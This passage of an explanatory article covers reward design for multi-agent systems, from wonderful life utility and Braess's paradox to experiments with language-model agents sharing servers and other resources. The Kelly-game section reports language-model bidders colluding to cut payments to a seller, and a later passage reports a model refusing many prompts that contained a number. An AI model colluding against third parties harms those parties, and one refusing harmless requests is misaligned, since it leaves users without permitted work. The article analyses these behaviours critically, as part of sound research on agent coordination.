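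A team reward is factored by definition, but its learnability is poor in large systems. Suppose the company has 100 resources like the one above, and one agent is deciding whether to join a resource with four users. Joining would raise welfare by 1. Other agents are experimenting, so each of the other 99 resources independently has five users half the time and seven users half the time, for a welfare of 25 or 21. The agent's team reward therefore has a standard deviation of about 20, and the agent would have to try each option more than 3,000 times before the difference of 1 was twice its standard error. With a marginal-contribution reward, the agent gets 1 for joining and 0 for staying out, so it can learn the difference by trying each option once.

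Wolpert and Tumer call their version of this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The designer computes it in three steps:

1. Record what all agents did, and calculate the world utility G.
2. Replace agent i's action with a null action, such as staying out, leave the other agents' actions as they were, and calculate G again.
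3. Subtract the second result from the first.

If z is the record of what everyone did, and z with i set to null is the altered record, the reward is

WLUᵢ = G(z) − G(z with i set to null).

As with Groves payments, agent i cannot change the last term, so the reward is factored. The subtraction also removes most of the noise from other agents' activity, which improves learnability.

To calculate the wonderful life utility, the designer needs only the record and a way to score it, which Wolpert and Tumer consider a major strength. Unlike the Clarke payment, it doesn't require the designer to work out what the others would have done without the agent. In the example with twelve agents, the designer compares five users with four, even though another agent might have joined if the agent had really been absent.

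The null action can be any fixed action. If the designer used joining as the null action, an agent facing four other users would get 0 for joining and −1 for staying out, so the difference would still be 1. Wolpert and Tumer report that the choice of null action can affect performance, but that over a wide range of choices it doesn't change whether their method beats team rewards.

An action can also have later effects, as when a packet lengthens a queue that other packets will join. Designers then have to set to null everything the action affects, which Wolpert and Tumer call its effect set. They can usually only estimate this set. If they leave out something important, the reward may no longer be factored. Including too much keeps the reward factored, but agents take longer to learn from it.

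### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the El Farol problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if no more than 60 go. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong because everyone acts on it. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is too crowded.

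Suppose a quiet evening is worth 1, a crowded one −1 and an evening at home 0. Welfare is highest, at 60, when exactly 60 people go. That is also an equilibrium, but they have no way of knowing which 60 should go. If they all randomise in the same way and each cares only about their own evening, each goes with a probability of about 60%. The bar is then crowded about half the time, and welfare averages 0.

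Team rewards and marginal-contribution rewards both do better because they lead people to take into account that one visitor too many spoils the evening for everyone. With either, there is an equilibrium in which each person goes about half the time, the bar is rarely crowded, and welfare averages about 48. Welfare falls short of 60 because people still can't coordinate on who should go.

In their 1999 survey, Wolpert and Tumer list variants of the El Farol problem among the early successes of their approach, though they describe the test problems as artificial.

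### Packet routing and Braess's paradox

Networks often send each packet along the path that is fastest for that packet. This ignores how much the packet delays others, and it can produce Braess's paradox, in which adding a link slows every packet down.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the paradox with two highways between the same towns. Each highway has a section that costs each driver 10x if x drivers use it, and another that costs 50 + x. Six drivers split evenly, so each pays 30 + 53 = 83. A new road, which costs 10 + x, then connects the highways, so drivers can take both 10x sections and skip the other two. The new road cuts a lone driver's cost from 61 to 31. But with six drivers, two end up on each of the three routes, and everyone pays 92.

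The first driver to take the new road cuts their own travel time from 83 to 81. The three drivers on the other highway each take 10 longer, because the first driver joins them on their 10x section. The two drivers still on the old route each save 1. Total travel time rises by 26, from 498 to 524. Under a marginal-contribution reward, the driver would lose 26 by switching instead of gaining 2, and so would stay on the old route.

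Wolpert and Tumer tested this idea in simulated networks of five to eighteen routers. A learning agent at each router chose where to send packets based on the most similar situation in its past data. The designers based each agent's reward on a rough estimate of its effect set, which they made by removing all traffic to the same destination and ignoring delays after the current batch of packets. They compared the agents with an ideal shortest-path algorithm that always had the recent load on every router. The table shows the average cost per packet before and after they added links, for one load on each of four networks.

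| Network | Shortest path, before | Shortest path, after | Learning agents, before | Learning agents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 71.10 | 81.61 | 71.41 | 69.88 |
| Butterfly | 123.3 | 133.3 | 124.0 | 122.5 |
| Ray | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
| Bootes | 41.07 | 50.47 | 41.07 | 44.13 |

Across all 26 comparisons that Wolpert and Tumer report, extra links raised the cost in 18 with shortest-path routing and in five with the learning agents. The largest increases were about 31% and 7%, respectively. They say that shortest-path routing cost as much as 32% more than their method, but in one of their results it cost 41% more (8.35 compared with 5.93).

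In these tests, about half of the learning agents' routing decisions came from a version of the algorithm that knew the load on every router. Without this help, the agents did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on the larger Ray network, where even a little help put them ahead. The results are therefore better evidence for the reward than for the learning method, which the paper itself calls extraordinarily crude.

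### When agents choose among several resources

Later work on utility design examines how bad the worst equilibrium can be under different rewards. In the usual model, agents choose among resources, and a resource of value v yields welfare v·w(k) if k agents use it. The designer chooses a function f, and each user receives a reward of v·f(k). Setting f(k) = w(k)/k splits the welfare equally among users, while setting f(k) = w(k) − w(k − 1) gives each user its marginal contribution.

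Paccagnan and colleagues prove that, of all such rules, only equal shares always add up to the system's welfare. With one resource of value 1 and k users, the rewards add up to w(k) only if each user gets w(k)/k. Marginal contributions don't always add up to welfare. In the twelve-agent example, they total 5 when there are five users, while welfare is 25.

The missing 20 doesn't matter when a company builds the agents, because a reward is then only a number in a program, not money that customers have to share. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) therefore argues that designers have no reason to require budget balance and can get better results without it. In their 1999 survey, Wolpert and Tumer also questioned whether designed agents should trade with money. Trade links agents' payoffs because one agent receives what another pays, and this link can help with one world utility but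 hurt with another.

Team rewards and marginal-contribution rewards have the same worst equilibria, even with many resources. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) points out that the two rewards differ only by a term that the agent's own choice can't affect. Marginal-contribution rewards can make learning easier, but they can't remove a bad equilibrium that exists under a team reward.

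Suppose two servers, P and Q, can each cache one file, and the company wants to serve as many requests as possible. If both cache the same file, the second copy doesn't increase the number of requests served. This is a coverage problem, in which only the first agent on a resource adds to welfare.

Server P can store file X, which gets 20 requests an hour, or Y, which gets 18. Server Q can store X or Z, which gets only 2. The best choice is Y on P and X on Q, for a total of 38. But if P starts with X and Q with Z, the total is 22, and it would fall to 20 if only P switched to Y or only Q switched to X. A team reward therefore gives neither server a reason to switch on its own.

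Equal shares solve this problem. Q switches to X because half of 20 requests is more than 2, and P then switches to Y. But equal shares can cause crowding. Suppose each server can store either X or its own local file, which gets 9 requests. If both store X, each gets a reward of 10, so neither switches, and together they serve 20 requests instead of the 29 they would serve if one switched.

An optimised rule gives each of two users 41.8% of a file's value instead of 50%. This is enough to attract Q to X in the first case, but in the second case the reward is 8.36, which is less than the 9 a server could get from its local file. The table shows how many requests are served in the worst equilibrium under each rule.

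| Files available | Best possible | Team or marginal contribution | Equal shares | Optimised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: X (20) or Y (18); Q: X or Z (2) | 38 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Both: X (20) or a local file (9) | 29 | 29 | 20 | 29 |
| Both: X (20) or a local file (8) | 28 | 28 | 20 | 20 |

The last row shows that no rule here is always best. With local files worth 8, a reward of 8.36 is just enough to keep both servers on X.

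### How designers find better rules

Designers can find the best f with a linear program similar to the one for tolls. It has one unknown for each possible number of users and one for the guarantee. For coverage problems, Paccagnan and colleagues derive an explicit formula. If f(1) = 1, f never rises with the number of users, and there is no limit on the number of agents, the worst equilibrium reaches at least 1/(1 + M) of the best possible welfare, where M is the largest value of

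j·f(j) − f(j + 1)

over all numbers of users j, or the limit that these values approach. The first term is what j users of a resource receive together, and the second is what one more agent would get by joining them.

With marginal contributions, f(1) is 1 and f(2) is 0, so M is 1 and the guarantee is 1/2. A lone user keeps the full reward, and nobody has a reason to join and push that user towards something else, which is how P and Q get stuck. With equal shares, the expression is j/(j + 1), which approaches 1 as j grows, so the guarantee is again 1/2. Equal shares can cause crowding, since many users can keep sharing a reward even though all but one add nothing.

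The optimised rule makes the expression the same for every j. It gives each user 1, 0.418, 0.254 or 0.180 times the resource's value when there are one, two, three or four users. M is then about 0.582, and the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more across all problems of this general kind, even with central control.

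Vehicle-target assignment is a less extreme example. Each vehicle chooses a target and has an 80% chance of reaching it, so sending a second vehicle to the same target raises the chance that at least one arrives from 80% to 96%. The next table gives the price of anarchy (here, the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare) for up to ten vehicles. It also gives the worst ratio Paccagnan and colleagues found in 100,000 random cases with ten vehicles and eleven targets.

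| Rule | Guarantee | Worst simulated case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

They also simulated 100 network nodes that each stored up to five of 1,000 data items, such as films. The nodes served more requests under the optimised rule than under equal shares, both on average and in the worst cases. Each node could change its choice of what to store in each round, and in the runs where they counted rounds, the nodes settled on their choices after at most 11.

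Chandan and his co-authors tested the approach on 100,000 random welfare functions for up to ten agents. In each, extra users never lowered welfare but added less and less to it. The price of anarchy here is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The optimised rules reduced it by a factor of about 1.144 on average compared with a team reward.

The gains can be larger on congested resources with rising costs. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, consider up to 20 agents and resources whose total cost is proportional to kᵈ when k agents use them. They measure each rule by the cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. The table shows how many times higher this ratio is under the simpler rules than under the optimised one.

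| d | Shapley shares | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| 1.8 | 1.17 | 1.45 |
| 2.0 | 1.24 | 1.49 |

When d = 1, each user's cost doesn't depend on the others, so there is nothing to improve. The case d = 2 matches the linear delays in the discussion of tolls. Shapley shares correspond to no toll, and marginal contributions correspond to the marginal-cost toll.

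If extra users make a resource more valuable to one another, so that welfare rises faster than the number of users, rewarding each user with an equal share of the welfare gives the best possible guarantee. But such a resource is the opposite of rival, and the guarantee can still be weak. With 20 agents and welfare proportional to the square of the number of users, it is only 5% of the best possible welfare.

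These guarantees may not hold for a resource that can become overloaded, because the results for coverage and vehicle-target problems assume that an extra user never reduces welfare. In the example with twelve agents, welfare falls after the fifth user and is negative with eleven. Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions has weaker guarantees than equal shares in some of these studies, but in that example it leads to the best outcome, while equal shares lose most or all of the possible welfare.

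### Worst cases, typical cases and missing information

A rule with the best guarantee may not give the best typical result. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) compares an optimised rule, equal shares and a team reward in 1,000 random cases for each of three parameter settings. The team reward had the worst single result in every setting, but also the highest median and 25th percentile. A designer who can restart the agents after a poor result may prefer the team reward or marginal contributions, while one with only one attempt has more reason to use the optimised rule.

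*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* studies a related trade-off between the worst equilibrium and the best one. The best allocation is always an equilibrium under a team reward, but it may not be under an optimised rule. In the case with local files worth 8, the best allocation has X on one server and a local file on the other. Under the optimised rule, the server with the local file would switch to X because its reward would rise from 8 to 8.36.

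The choice of rule also depends on what agents can observe. An equal share falls as the number of users rises, so an agent that sees only some of the others may overestimate its share. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) lets the designer give each agent a different rule, based on the number of users the agent can see. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) finds numerically that marginal contributions give the best guarantee for coverage problems with "blind" agents, whose information about the others is restricted. A more complex optimised rule would not improve the guarantee in that case.

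### Recent work on payments and language-model agents

*Compensation Design* (2026) studies how to use Shapley shares and marginal contributions to pay agents that have their own costs for contributing to a joint result. If contributions have diminishing returns and each agent's cost is below a limit, payments proportional to marginal contributions guarantee an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Shapley payments lack this general guarantee, which the paper calls unexpected because they provide it in many related problems. Diminishing returns can make an agent's contribution worth less when others also contribute, but this differs from a busy server, where one agent's use can directly slow another's work.

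*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its agents start with separate interests, reason about one another's marginal contributions, negotiate prices for tasks, and redistribute the reward afterwards. Hua and colleagues report that the method improved cooperation in two games and a software-engineering simulation. These tests involved dividing the gains from joint work, not rationing a rival resource such as bandwidth or computing time.

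The method also relies on the models' own estimates of what each agent contributed. Because the agents negotiate these estimates, the result may depend on which agent argues more persuasively, while an exact Shapley share is calculated from the welfare of different groups of agents. On a shared server, the company could avoid this problem by calculating marginal contributions itself. It could remove one agent's jobs from an hour's log and work out how much less the others would have waited.

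Wolpert and Tumer assume that agents learn from their rewards. The company's language models can do this if it trains them on marginal contributions. If it only describes the reward in a prompt, it depends on the models to understand and pursue that goal without such training.

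## How do language-model agents behave when they share capacity?

Language-model agents can waste a shared resource because their incentives conflict or because they reason alike. Their incentives conflict when an agent gains by using the resource even though the others lose more than it gains. Payments address this by making the agent bear the others' loss. Copies of one model that read the same information tend to make the same choice, even when each would do better to choose differently from the rest.

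Suppose there were a second, identical two-slot server, so that agents A to E had four slots for their five jobs. If all five sent their jobs to the first server, only two jobs would run and the second server would sit idle. An agent that switched alone would be certain of a slot instead of having a 2/5 chance, so it already has a reason to switch. A toll on the first server would strengthen that reason, but if all five agents responded in the same way, they would all move to the second server and again only two jobs would run. The agents need a way to choose differently from one another, such as random choices or assigned roles.

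### Sixteen agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which 16 agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent could send its job to a large server that completed six jobs a round, send it to a small server that completed two, or wait. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the other agents could try again in the next round. The agents could not communicate. Each had instructions to complete its own job, with no goal for the group.

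All agents in a group ran on the same model. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sol and Opus used a medium amount of reasoning, and the others used little or none.

In one test with Luna, both servers worked throughout, and agents saw how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups behaved the same way.

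| Round | Requests to the large server | Requests to the small server | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

In an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, language-model agents sent 16 jobs to a large server and a small one, and could see how many requests each had received. The servers could have completed all the jobs in two rounds, but the last two jobs finished in the fourth. After the first round, every rejected agent saw that the small server had been idle and switched to it. After the second, they all switched back. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried the large server again, and the groups finished sooner. As in the El Farol problem, showing everyone which option is free can lead them all to crowd it.

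The same request counts also helped after an outage. In the main experiment, the large server was down for the first two rounds and then recovered. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still showed the server as down when the last round began. In one set of runs with Haiku, 74.0% of jobs missed the deadline without request counts and 19.8% with them, because all the agents could tell from one successful request that the server was working again. In one set of runs with Luna, a 69-word explanation that the server might recover cut missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%.

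### Nine requests for six places

To separate discovering capacity from using it, Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds so that nine agents remained for the last one. Each agent learned that the large server had just completed a job. Together, the servers could complete eight of the nine remaining jobs. But in all 24 groups of Haiku agents, all nine chose the large server, which completed six jobs while the small server received none.

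This outcome is not an equilibrium, because an agent sharing the large server with eight others has a 6/9 chance of success but would be certain to succeed at the small one. The following table compares this outcome with what agents would achieve by choosing in other ways.

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed on average |
|---|---|
| All choose the large server | 6.00 |
| Each chooses it with a probability of 81%, the equilibrium if all randomise alike | 7.29 |
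| Each chooses it with a probability of 74%, the best if all randomise alike | 7.40 |
| Seven have the role of using the large server, and two the small one | 8.00 |

The gaps between the rows show how many jobs are lost to each problem. Conflicting incentives account for only 0.11 of a job, because agents that randomise out of self-interest choose the large server only slightly too often. Agents lose 1.29 jobs by choosing alike and another 0.60 because they have no assigned roles. Charging each agent for the harm it causes could therefore recover very little here.

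All five models completed fewer than 7.40 jobs on average in this test. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent nearly every request to the large server and completed about six jobs. The extra reasoning by Sol and Opus did not prevent this crowding. Gemini overused the small server instead, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and completed 4.88 jobs.

At first, the agents did not know that nine of them remained. When Ezaki and colleagues told them, Haiku still chose the large server every time. Luna's response depended on the layout of the status report. With one layout, the share of agents choosing the large server rose from 71.3% to 91.7%, and with another it fell from 100% to 79.6%. In an earlier experiment on route choice, Ezaki and colleagues had warned every agent that others might follow the same advice. The warning shifted all the agents' choices in the same direction, so the congestion continued.

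### Different numbers and assigned roles

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. They used each number equally often in both arrangements, so the arrangements differed only in how the same prompts were distributed among the groups. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

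| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Giving the agents in a group different numbers improved how Sol's requests were spread within each group, but barely changed the total sent to the large server, which was 158 of 216 with different numbers and 160 with the same number. In a separate test, Sol never chose the small server when given a number below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Different numbers therefore divided a group between the servers, whereas a high number shared by all nine agents could send most of them to the small server.

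Explicit rules worked for some models that did not use the numbers. One rule told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the small server and all others to use the large one. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Another rule gave instructions only to agents below 0.22 and left the rest free to choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents free to choose also used the small server.

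Even the complete rule leaves some capacity unused, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies from group to group. Agents choosing independently at random can't complete more than 7.40 jobs on average in a single round, and the 7.46 is higher because of the particular numbers drawn. To complete eight every time, somebody has to assign the servers, or the agents need another round.

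Crowding costs nothing if there is enough time or capacity. Suppose n jobs remain, with h rounds left, and the two servers complete a and b jobs a round. If every agent chooses the first server, the number of jobs that miss the deadline unnecessarily is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

With nine jobs and one round left, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With two rounds left, it is 9 − 9 = 0, because the large server can finish all nine jobs by itself. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. An operator whose users can wait may therefore not need to spread their requests.

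These experiments used only two servers and one kind of recovery, and no agent had instructions to help the group. The models also behaved differently on different days. For example, with identical prompts and no news of a successful request, the share of Haiku agents that chose the large server ranged from 26% to 45%. Opus refused to answer 72 of 216 requests when its prompt contained a number, so its results are weak evidence of whether random numbers would help it.

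### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1960s, is another test of coordination. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they are in a deadlock, where nobody can eat until somebody lets go. The forks are rival, but a deadlock benefits nobody, so the main difficulty is again that everyone acts alike.

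*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models and a program that chose its moves at random on this problem. Each episode lasted up to 30 steps, and at each step an agent could take a fork, release what it held or wait. An episode counted as a deadlock if every fork was in use and no agent held two, or if the steps ran out before all agents had eaten enough. Each model was tested for 20 or 30 episodes.

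| Agent | Deadlocks when all act at once | Meals per step when all act at once | Deadlocks when agents take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0.303 | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, random moves led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models did, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Three of the models still produced more meals per step than random moves did. Taking turns eliminated deadlocks for most models. Claude's deadlocks in that version were mostly standoffs that lasted until time ran out, and about 36% of its actions in those episodes were waits.

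The researchers then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

| Change to the rules or the prompt | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.557 |
| Advice to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait at random before taking a fork | 0% | 0.275 |
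| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.733 |

Under the fixed order, agents in even-numbered seats were told to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats the left. This worked best because each agent's role fitted with its neighbours' roles. Random waiting also prevented deadlocks, but the agents ate much less. Three rounds of messages gave the agents time to agree on different moves but required four to five times as many model calls, while the fixed order required only an extra paragraph in the prompt.

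Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around a model, not its capability, determine whether agents coordinate, but their experiment supports only part of this claim. The rules clearly matter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model on which they tested the messages and prompts. Under the same rules, however, the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%.

### A reward for eating nothing

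Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models in a five-round version in which agents took turns in random order. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Because the rules had changed, these rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

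The study is most useful as a warning about designed rewards. It scored each episode by

r = N + 0.5M − 0.3V − 0.1I,

where N is 1 if there was no deadlock and 0 otherwise, M is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, V is the variance of meals across agents, and I is the share of actions in which an agent chose only to think. Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller open model, scored 0.827 on average without eating a single meal. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ate but scored only 0.454 and 0.676. Mistral-Small earned its score almost entirely by avoiding deadlock.

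The fairness term makes this worse. If one of five agents eats one meal in an otherwise empty episode, M adds 0.02 to the score but V subtracts 0.048, so the group would score higher if that agent didn't eat. For all four of the newer proprietary models, the penalty for unequal meals was larger on average than the bonus for eating. If the designer wants the agents to eat, the reward isn't factored in Wolpert and Tumer's sense.

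Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained another open model, Qwen3-14B, on this reward. After training, M fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and the deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90%. The average reward did not change significantly. They trained the model only once and did not try a different reward, so we can't tell whether the reward caused the decline.

### The El Farol problem with three or four agents

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 versions of the El Farol problem. In each round, three or four language-model agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity and recent attendance but could not communicate.

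Their best-known comparison involves four agents and a capacity of two. Smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and larger models in 72.5%. If each agent had tossed a coin, overload would have occurred in 31.25% of rounds. (Mori and Johnson also give a baseline of 25.9%, but that is for three agents with a capacity of one, each of which makes a request with a probability of 1/3.)

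The coin-toss baseline shows what an operator could achieve with a simple random rule, not what self-interested agents should do under the experiment's payoffs. An agent gained 1 if it made a request and there was no overload, or if it stayed away and there was overload. Otherwise, it lost 1. An agent that stayed away to protect the resource therefore lost 1 whenever overload was avoided.

These payoffs make overload an equilibrium. Suppose three of the four agents make requests every round. Each of the three loses 1. If one of them stayed away, the overload would end, but that agent would still lose 1. If all four agents randomise in the same way, each makes a request about 65% of the time in equilibrium.

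| Four agents, capacity of two | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Each agent tosses a coin | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Equilibrium in which all randomise alike | 57% |
| Larger models | 73% |

By this standard, the smaller models caused slightly less overload than self-interested agents that randomise. If staying away always had a payoff of 0, agents in equilibrium would make a request half of the time, and overload would fall to 31%. A designer could remove much of the incentive for overload by changing that one payoff.

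The larger models still did worse than the equilibrium, but the experiment can't show that their size was the reason. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the agents' prompts and the method of adding randomness. In some runs, the program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions. Mori and Johnson acknowledge these differences but give no confidence intervals for the two rates.

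Another of Mori and Johnson's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. Overload requires at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have taken part in overload in at least 54% of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a group that averaged 20.6%.

The models are also old. The small ones were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the large ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference between these two sets is weak evidence of how today's models would behave.

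Personality had a larger effect than model size. In runs with three agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents that expected trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%. But agents that rarely requested the resource, many of them prompted to be cautious, went long periods without it. The longest of these periods averaged 73.5 rounds per agent.

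Mori and Johnson attribute overload to similar reasoning, which makes agents' decisions correlated, but they measured almost no correlation in these runs. Even independent agents can overload a resource if each requests it too often. For example, three independent agents that each make a request 80% of the time would overload a single slot in 90% of rounds. The agents in these runs thus shared a tendency to make requests, whereas the Luna agents switched servers in unison. Mori and Johnson suggest that a language model should set only the probability of a request and leave the draw to a random number generator. This would correct both patterns if the model chose a suitable probability.

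### Bidders that lower their bids together

Agents may coordinate at someone else's expense. Yao and colleagues had two Gemini Pro agents play their proportional-sharing game, the Kelly game, in which each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium.

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium. When told to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly. In a third prompt, they were told that if all bidders lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. They were also advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, the bids fell quickly, and in one round they were 0.1 and 0.2.

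| Bids | Agents' net payoffs | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 and 1.13 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

The agent that bid 0.1 got a smaller share than its rival but earned more than it would have in equilibrium. It kept its bid at 0.1 so that each would get 0.90 if the other matched it.

Yao and colleagues describe this as progress towards the social optimum, but their measure counts only the bidders' net payoffs, not the seller's revenue. Since both agents value the resource at 2, lower bids only move money from the seller to the bidders, which resembles collusion more than cooperation. Lower bids would benefit the group as a whole only if the agents owned the resource together and would otherwise lose the money to an outsider.

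Lower bids don't improve the allocation when agents value the resource differently, either. If all agents cut their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same, and so does any loss of welfare.

The prompt explained the collusive plan and how to enforce it, so the experiment shows that language models can carry out such a plan, but not that they would think of one. Yao and colleagues show only three trials of this version. Still, the simulated oil refineries that learned to pay less for pollution permits were not given a plan.

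One finding was that groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see one another's actions, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. A seller might therefore make collusion harder by publishing only the sum of the bids. With two bidders, this would conceal nothing, because each could subtract its own bid from the total to find the other's.

### Honest bids in an auction

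Clarke payments make honesty the best strategy, but a language model may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested this in auctions for a single item, where the Clarke payment is the second-highest bid. Each of two fairly small models from Meta's Llama family was tested in 30 auctions, with three agents that valued the item at 40, 65 and 90.

With both models, the agent that valued the item most won it in all 30 auctions. The winning agent always bid exactly 90 when it ran on Llama 4 Scout, but did so only once when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Winning bids with Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 75 to 100.

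Albayaydh and Zhao correctly conclude that a mechanism's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the agents' behaviour. However, the theory guarantees only that agents cannot gain by lying, not that they will be honest. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from its inaccurate bids. If the second agent bids 65, any higher bid wins the item at a price of 65, so the errors did no harm in these auctions.

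These misreports would matter if the agents' values were closer together. For an agent that valued the item at 90, a bid of 75 would have lost to a bid of 80, and the agent would have missed a profit of 10. A bid of 100 would have beaten a bid of 95, but at a loss of 5. An operator should therefore check how accurate the reports are as well as who wins. The experiment covers only the simplest form of the Clarke payment. An agent that wants several slots, or whose use slows others down, has to report many more values and so has more chances to get them wrong.

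### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change their own incentives through agreements. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde describes *CoopEval* (2026), which compares four ways to support cooperation among agents whose goals the designer can't control. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. With mediation, they can let a third party act for them, and its choice can depend on which other agents have done the same. The other two are repeated play with the same partners, and reputation, where an agent can see how a new partner has treated others.

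The ten-agent version of Apt's Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the first two could work on a shared resource. Heavy use raises an agent's own payoff by 3 but lowers every other agent's by 1, so all ten choose it and each ends up with 3 instead of the 9 they would get if none did.

- **Contract:** The agents agree that anyone who uses the resource heavily pays 1 to each of the others. Heavy use then gains an agent 3 but costs it 9. As with a Groves payment, the agent bears the whole loss that it causes, but here the money goes to those who suffer the loss.
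- **Mediator:** The agents let a mediator choose for them. If all ten take part, it makes them all hold back, and each gets 9. If one stays out, the mediator has the other nine use the resource heavily, so the outsider gets at most 3.

In *CoopEval*, six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. Most of the games were social dilemmas, in which individual and group interests conflict. A score of 0 represents the outcome in which nobody cooperates, and 1 represents the cooperative outcome. Tewolde reports average scores for four of the dilemmas.

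| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the partner's history and its former partners' histories | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.321 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, because a contract makes the new incentives explicit and a mediator leaves the agent a simple choice of whether to delegate. A reputation system requires an agent to interpret other agents' past behaviour, and more history made the scores worse.

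The ranking could change with other versions of the same mechanisms. Agents in *CoopEval* proposed and voted on contracts and mediators, which may have helped them agree. Tewolde also does not separate games with rival resources from the others, so the scores show how models deal with conflicting incentives rather than how well they would ration a server. Like the Kelly game, the scores do not show who loses when agents cooperate. Tewolde warns that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against third parties. For example, bidders could sign a contract to keep their bids low.

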